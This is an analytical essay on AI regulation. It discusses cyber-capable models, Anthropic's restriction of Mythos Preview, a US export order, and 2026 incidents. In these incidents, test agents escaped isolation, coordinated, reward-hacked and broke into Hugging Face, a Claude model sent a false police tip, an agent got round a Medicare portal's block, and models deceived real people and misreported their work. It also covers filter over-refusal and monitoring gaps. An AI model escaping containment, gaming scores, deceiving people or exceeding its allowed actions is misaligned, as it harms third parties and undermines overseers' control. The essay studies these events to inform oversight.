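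The exact percentage matters less to the case for oversight than the dispute suggests, because even if AI did only half of the work, it still saved the attackers a lot of labour. A more important uncertainty is what they would have achieved without AI, since state-backed hackers broke into companies long before chatbots existed.

Hacking was already a crime, but prosecutors can do very little about hackers whom another government employs and protects. Anthropic could at least close their accounts, because it was monitoring how customers used the model. Under the principle of punishing only the misuser, it would have had no duty to monitor them. Such cases also seem fairly common. One catalogue of threat research lists 37 labelled groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, though a label does not show how much harm a group did.

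### The tests of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level security tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

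AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over in a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

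| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |

With only ten attempts, chance may explain some of the difference between three successes and six. AISI's simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once it was inside their networks, and that nobody yet knew whether it could beat a well-defended one. This is not very reassuring, because many hospitals, schools and small firms are poorly defended.

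The trend is easier to interpret than any single result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

Some people in the security industry thought that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighed the public evidence and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Its gain at discovering flaws was much less clear. Partner organisations reported many new vulnerabilities after they got the model, but Anthropic had also given them up to $100m of free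 use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the heavily audited curl software, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The Frontier Model Forum testified that the cyber capabilities of frontier models follow a long-standing trend and did not jump unexpectedly, but that they pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. A regulator could accept both statements, and if the trend was visible for years, there was time to prepare for it.

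### Anthropic's decision to restrict the model

Anthropic decided by itself not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains why. Over a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic reported both to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement. For many flaws that were still unfixed, it published only a digital fingerprint and promised the details once a fix was in place.

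The company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It said it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials, and AISI tested the model before deployment. Some of the people with most at stake, such as the customers of small software companies outside the programme, had no say in the decision and probably didn't know anyone was making it.

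There is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. The developer Willison (2026) endorsed it on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic knew the model better than any official could, and it acted within weeks, whereas a new law might have taken years. A company that cared only about sales would probably have released the model. The restriction also gave defenders a useful head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

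The partners' head start is temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to 10 months during 2025. If that gap also holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between August and November 2026. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, and the partners have to do it before other developers catch up.

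The other weakness is that Anthropic's decision bound only Anthropic. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which matched the first tested version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed, which counts against the more alarming predictions. But Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview the partners received was much better at exploiting flaws than GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI's launch does not show that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been safe.

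Anthropic also chose who would get protection first. Its choices look sensible, since it estimated that, for most of the newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But an organisation it turned down had nowhere to appeal, and the partners included some of the company's largest potential customers. By October 2026 the company had set up three tiers of access for security professionals, but it still decides who qualifies.

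### What a regulator could have added

A regulator could have applied Anthropic's decision of 7 April to more than one company, though it probably would not have made a better decision. If every developer had to test for hacking skills before release and report the results to a body like AISI, a less careful company with an equally capable model could not skip the tests. The regulator could also have published the conditions for access, heard complaints from organisations that were left out, and checked the evidence for Anthropic's claims while outsiders were still arguing about them. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of security work.

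Two months later, the US government did intervene, and the result is a warning that some oversight can be worse than none. At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive about two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

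Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. When it examined the method, it found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model with a weakness of that kind would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had information that it did not share. But if officials had better reasons, neither Anthropic nor its customers could judge them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

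In the same statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. The point is sound, even though Anthropic had just lost access to its own product and had every reason to want a fair process. The June order sorted users by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model, and it cut off the defenders along with everyone else. A law written in advance could have required officials to give reasons and allowed the company to answer them before its customers lost access.

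### Obedience and misuse

Making a model more reliable may also make it more dangerous when misused. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Honest customers also want this reliability. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's invented login details were a nuisance to the attackers, and a more dependable model would not have made that error.

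Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, develop this into a general argument about future AI that is better than people at every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned system might take power from people, but an aligned one, which tries to do what its designers or users want, will also try to help them dominate or kill others if that is what they want. It will also keep to a long plan that an unreliable system would spoil. Many of the techniques developers now use to make models helpful and honest therefore also make them more useful to a malicious user.

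Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round that training. A model with a strong goal of resisting misuse would be harder to trick, but it might also resist its developers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goals. Much safety research tries to avoid that risk.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inescapable. It is sharpest when a system serves one user or company and gives no weight to anyone else. A system designed to respect the interests of everyone it affects would, in principle, be both aligned and hard to misuse. They also favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. Above all, they emphasise governance. Outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability, know-your-customer checks and less racing between developers could each reduce one of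 the two dangers without obviously increasing the other. Publicly releasing a powerful model's weights is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but lets anyone remove the safeguards.

They call their conclusions speculative, and the systems they have in mind do not exist yet. But the practical part of the argument already applies to current models. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview rather than trying to make the model less capable or less obedient. This reduced misuse without making the model harder to control.

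Restrictions of this kind have drawbacks, which fall mostly on honest users. Suppose a model receives ten million legitimate questions about biology and ten from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops nine dangerous questions and 100,000 harmless ones. Many of Fable 5's users complained that its safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic later changed the biology filters to block fewer innocent questions. A regulator that punished developers for every dangerous answer, but never for a useless refusal, would push them to block more innocent questions. It would need to measure both kinds of error before setting a standard.

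## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: harm that no person intended

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Unlike in the 2025 hacks, where people used Claude as a tool, nobody had asked the models to break in and, as far as anyone has shown, nobody wanted them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning that each one took many steps towards a goal with tools such as a command line. The models entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them score well on the test.

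Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's technical report and an outside report, both from August 2026. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices without taking payment. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study risks from AI. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information. Their remit did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so information about what its staff decided, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

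### The warnings from May to July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models.

Signs of trouble had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent looked for a way onto the internet and failed. Four days later another agent left a note asking other agents for a file it lacked, and soon many agents were leaving notes, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe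 any action that followed.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity inside the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service, and on 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

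The isolation failed again, and on 8 July agents reached the internet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 found a new message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

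Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took passwords and keys, some belonging to other companies. Nobody was physically hurt. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI staff stopped the test after another alert, this one about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and recognised that their own agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI told the public the next day.

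### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not want. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, as it did with ChatGPT's sycophancy, so it also strengthens cheating that succeeds without being detected.

In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a cheat earns 1 if it goes undetected and −1 if the developer detects it. If the developer detects a share d of cheats, cheating earns an average of (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability h earns an average of h. Training therefore favours cheating whenever d is less than (1 − h)/2. To make honest attempts score higher, the developer must catch more than 10% of cheats on a task that the model can solve honestly 80% of the time, and more than half on an impossible task.

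ExploitGym contained many tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them work for longer.

The agents had learned to cheat during earlier training, not from the test, since an evaluation doesn't retrain the model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of behaviour became more common as the research model's training went on.

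The agents also didn't need the attack to get full marks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a shortcut to the answer for any task, and OpenAI was not checking how they got their answers, so they could have just submitted them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring system would fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. In either case, the agents were pursuing a better score, and OpenAI had told them to use only the intended method.

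None of this requires malice or consciousness, and neither did the pricing programs' responses to price cuts. The OpenAI agents are a harder case because they produced written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues report described the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% joined in. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, this would count as misalignment rather than a simple malfunction. But the reasoning was about scores and helping other agents, and a system trained this way needs stronger security and a better training process whether or not it has feelings.

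### Where an outside duty might have changed the outcome

| Date | What some OpenAI staff knew | What they did | Duty that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | No action described | Log and investigate every breach of a test's limits |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing the research network | Let the run continue | Stop any run whose agents exceed its limits |
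| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service | Repaired it | Report the takeover to an outside body |
| 7 July | The repair was finished, but leaders did not know about the message board | Resumed testing | Establish the cause before restarting |

The duty to stop the run on 27 June looks the most promising. Staff had two weeks before the intrusion and already knew which test was responsible. The duty would not have required anyone to predict an attack on Hugging Face. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the larger runs of July, but a proper inquiry into it might have.

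A duty to report on 5 July could also have helped because whoever wrote the full account for the regulator would first have had to ask colleagues what they knew. Some responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July takeover did not know about it. The regulator's own judgement would probably have come too late, since testing resumed after two days. A rule that suspended testing until the company had documented the cause would not have required the regulator to act quickly.

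Better monitoring might have worked too. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the system should do well on it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule is close to what a regulator might require, but OpenAI can drop it at any time.

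METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's experience supports the call for systematic logging. It searched 141,006 of its own test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to McKerchar of the security company Sophos. Two of the three had not noticed. A wider search later found a fourth case, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The records had existed for months, but nobody had checked them for break-ins.

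Outside investigation would be expensive. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. A regulator would face the same difficulty. It would also have to avoid making hacking tests so burdensome that companies ran fewer of them, because developers use those tests to find out whether a model is dangerous.

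### The gap in criminal law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation (Mondaq, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). An OpenAI employee who broke into Hugging Face by hand would have been an obvious defendant, but in July the agents broke in and no person intended them to. A court cannot convict an AI model. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeal court took the same view, that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but the person using it might. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) suggests that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

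Mondaq suggests that a company that disables safeguards but leaves a network connection open might still fall under the part of the Act that covers reckless damage. However, that offence also requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, so recklessness about the damage is not enough.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would happen and go ahead anyway. By 7 July some OpenAI staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. This warning brings the company closer to recklessness, but it falls far short of certainty that the agents would attack somebody else. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*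 (2026) reports that Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes, which nobody involved in this case did.

The gap may be justified. Criminal liability depends on a person's state of mind because prison is for people who chose to do wrong, and it would be harsh to imprison a researcher for running a safety test that went badly. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have committed a hacking offence, which weakens the argument that AI needs no rules of its own because hacking is already illegal.

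### The false murder tip

A much smaller incident shows the same gap. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case", and falsely claimed to remember somebody near the scene who matched the description.

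The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not told the model to avoid forms. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. No one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so nobody had the knowledge the offence requires.

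The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. A more convincing tip might have wasted investigators' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed that week to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). That explanation does not fit the tip very well, because no instruction prohibited sending it. A person drafting the instructions more carefully might have thought to cover forms, so the omission looks like ordinary carelessness.

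### What negligence and consumer protection can reach

Negligence law does not require a guilty mind. OpenAI's own timeline would help Hugging Face prove carelessness if it sued, since it is hard to call the danger unforeseeable after the events of 27 June and 5 July. For later incidents, Calo thinks foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". One obstacle is that American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

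The larger obstacle is that the victim has to sue. On 31 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being. It may have had good reasons, since its business depends on AI developers. Two of Anthropic's victims could not have sued because they did not know anything had happened.

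On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies partly on a California law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the state's hacking law applies to someone who acts "knowingly", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, and removing a defence does not prove what OpenAI knew.

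Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also brings a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. This claim is more interesting for the future because a court could order OpenAI to change how it works. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants an order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and changes the company's development practices. LASST may struggle to show that it has a right to sue, since the only harm it claims is the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

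The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices without proving intent. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. That standard fits a chatbot sold to the public better than a break-in during an internal test. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts and policymakers are considering the Commission's powers alongside the hacking statute and new federal laws, and that existing law may not give a clear answer.

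Strict liability would cover more cases than negligence does. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that an owner who puts no lock on a tiger's cage is responsible for what the tiger does. His example describes negligence, because the owner is at fault for leaving off the lock. Under the traditional law on wild animals, the owner pays however good the lock was. With a similar rule for AI, nobody would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have stopped the run on 27 June. OpenAI could easily pay for harm on this scale, so Shavell's problem of limited assets would not arise here. The rule would still not help victims who never learn they were harmed.

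### The British test of 122 runs

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described a test of models from Anthropic and OpenAI that had lowered safeguards and were deliberately given internet access. Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, report unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they had caused harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute said it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to.

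Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. Reading that figure as the failure rate of the products people use would introduce a much bigger error than chance does, because a developer normally adds filters, instructions and automatic review, and most customers do not ask for anything like the tasks in a security test. OpenAI says its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. If the British figure fell a hundredfold, which nobody has shown it would, it would be about one run in 1,200. That would matter for a service that ran millions of similar tasks, though nobody knows how many ordinary tasks are similar.

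A public body ran the test, which complicates the case for oversight. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do at its worst has to remove some safeguards, which risks causing the kind of incident it wants to prevent. Any duty to test would have to include rules for containing the test, and the regulator would have to follow them too.

### Poor engineering, "rogue" models and the value of alarm

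McKerchar calls the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks how such incidents end still depends on long-established security practice. Researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) likewise say the companies could do more to isolate their tests. They are largely right, as OpenAI's own remedies are mostly stricter isolation, closer monitoring and clearer authority to stop a run.

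An opponent of new oversight can argue that OpenAI needs better engineers, and that ordinary security standards and negligence law will give it a reason to hire them. But governments inspect boilers and aircraft because poor engineering can injure people who had no say in it. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. If several of the richest companies in the field made related mistakes within months of one another, leaving containment to each company's judgement looks unwise. The engineering explanation does support ordinary rules about isolation and logs over rules that treat AI as a mysterious new kind of criminal.

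Other critics object to the word "rogue". A guest on a BBC programme, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that such language is risky and said that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He has a point about Anthropic, since in one of its cases a model instructed to attack a fictional company attacked a real one with the same name. His description fits OpenAI's agents badly, because their instructions prohibited what they did. People still chose those agents' tasks, switched off the filters and restarted the test.

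Kurbalija and others who say that law should govern humans can accept all of this. They may argue that if people are responsible, it is already clear whom to pursue under the law. But knowing who is responsible has not been enough, because no criminal offence clearly fits these people and Hugging Face has chosen not to bring a civil claim.

Wijk and colleagues confirmed the scale of the break-in from the agents' messages and transcripts, so OpenAI did not invent it for marketing. Hugging Face also announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own part in it, and OpenAI then faced a lawsuit, a congressional investigation and pauses in its own work. A cynic could still say that AI companies gain from alarm, because a model that can break into a well-defended company sounds worth buying. OpenAI's report does call for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes", which is something OpenAI sells.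 But this suspicion is a better reason to doubt OpenAI's account of its own conduct than to doubt the break-in itself. The investigators could check what the agents wrote to one another, but nobody from outside had a mandate to ask the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June.

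## Whether the developers' own judgement is enough

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that was valuable to them, apparently without an order from any regulator. Their restraint is the best evidence that conscientious developers can govern themselves. The argument for self-governance is that the people who build a model understand it better than any official could, do not want it to hurt anyone, and will slow down when they see danger.

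### The pauses of August and September

In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for its results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them by attacking them, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI, which said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", was responding to the break-in and to early signs that its coming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. The new controls caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring a model added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run it.

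After finding that its models had broken into three outside organisations, Anthropic paused outsiders' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Eight days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,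 said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Shelving the model is stronger evidence of conscience than the training pauses, because the model was close to going on sale and OpenAI's own tests had found the fault, so the company was not reacting to a public embarrassment.

Most of the paused work has restarted. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. It resumed its other frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. It does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software.

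Before resuming advanced AI training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which it then fixed. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

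OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research described a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

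A short pause may be enough to repair a leak, but OpenAI alone decided when the repair was good enough. OpenAI promises to slow or stop when it finds that going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", and it also decides which risks are unacceptable. Even a scrupulous company may miss a danger. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

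### The Medicare portal

To their credit, the companies disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. By October it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more. But the companies also chose when to tell people, and the Australian government had reason to complain about the timing.

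On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, without the safeguards a public model usually has. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the block, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

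Nobody had asked the agent to break in, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and file names, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The delay was 83 days, counting from 19 June, the Australian date. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and 29 afterwards. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened only the second period. OpenAI would have had to examine what its agents were doing on other people's systems much sooner to shorten the first.

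The government was also slow to act. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Any reporting duty would need to specify which office reads the reports and when the public must be told.

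Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, and had learned that it was better to give people partial information early.

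Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, but the victim depended entirely on the intruder's honesty. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government was considering.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and that he had set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone committed an offence. As far as public reports show, the taskforce had not published its findings by late November. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which supplied much of the timeline. It is planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

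### Anthropic's change of policy

OpenAI had never clearly accepted the duty at issue in the Medicare delay, whereas Anthropic withdrew an explicit promise. In its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge from a new version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

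The condition suggests a concern that if a developer stops while close rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from companies that may be less careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given broader reasons for opposing a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

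This is a reasonable position for one company to take, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is for two developers, A and B, counting both profit and the risk of disaster.

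| | B is cautious | B moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A moves fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Companies A and B each get a payoff of 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both move fast, so both prefer mutual caution. But A does better by moving fast whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is cautious and 2 instead of 1 if B moves fast. The same is true for B, so both move fast and get 2 each. Neither wishes anyone harm, but each would be better off if somebody stopped both of them from moving fast.

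A penalty greater than 1 for moving fast removes the problem by making caution the better choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty is 1.5, a company that moves fast against a cautious rival gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get from caution. Against a fast rival it gets 0.5 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 it would get from caution. The penalty has to be larger if the regulator will miss some breaches. A penalty of 5 is enough only if the regulator catches more than one breach in five.

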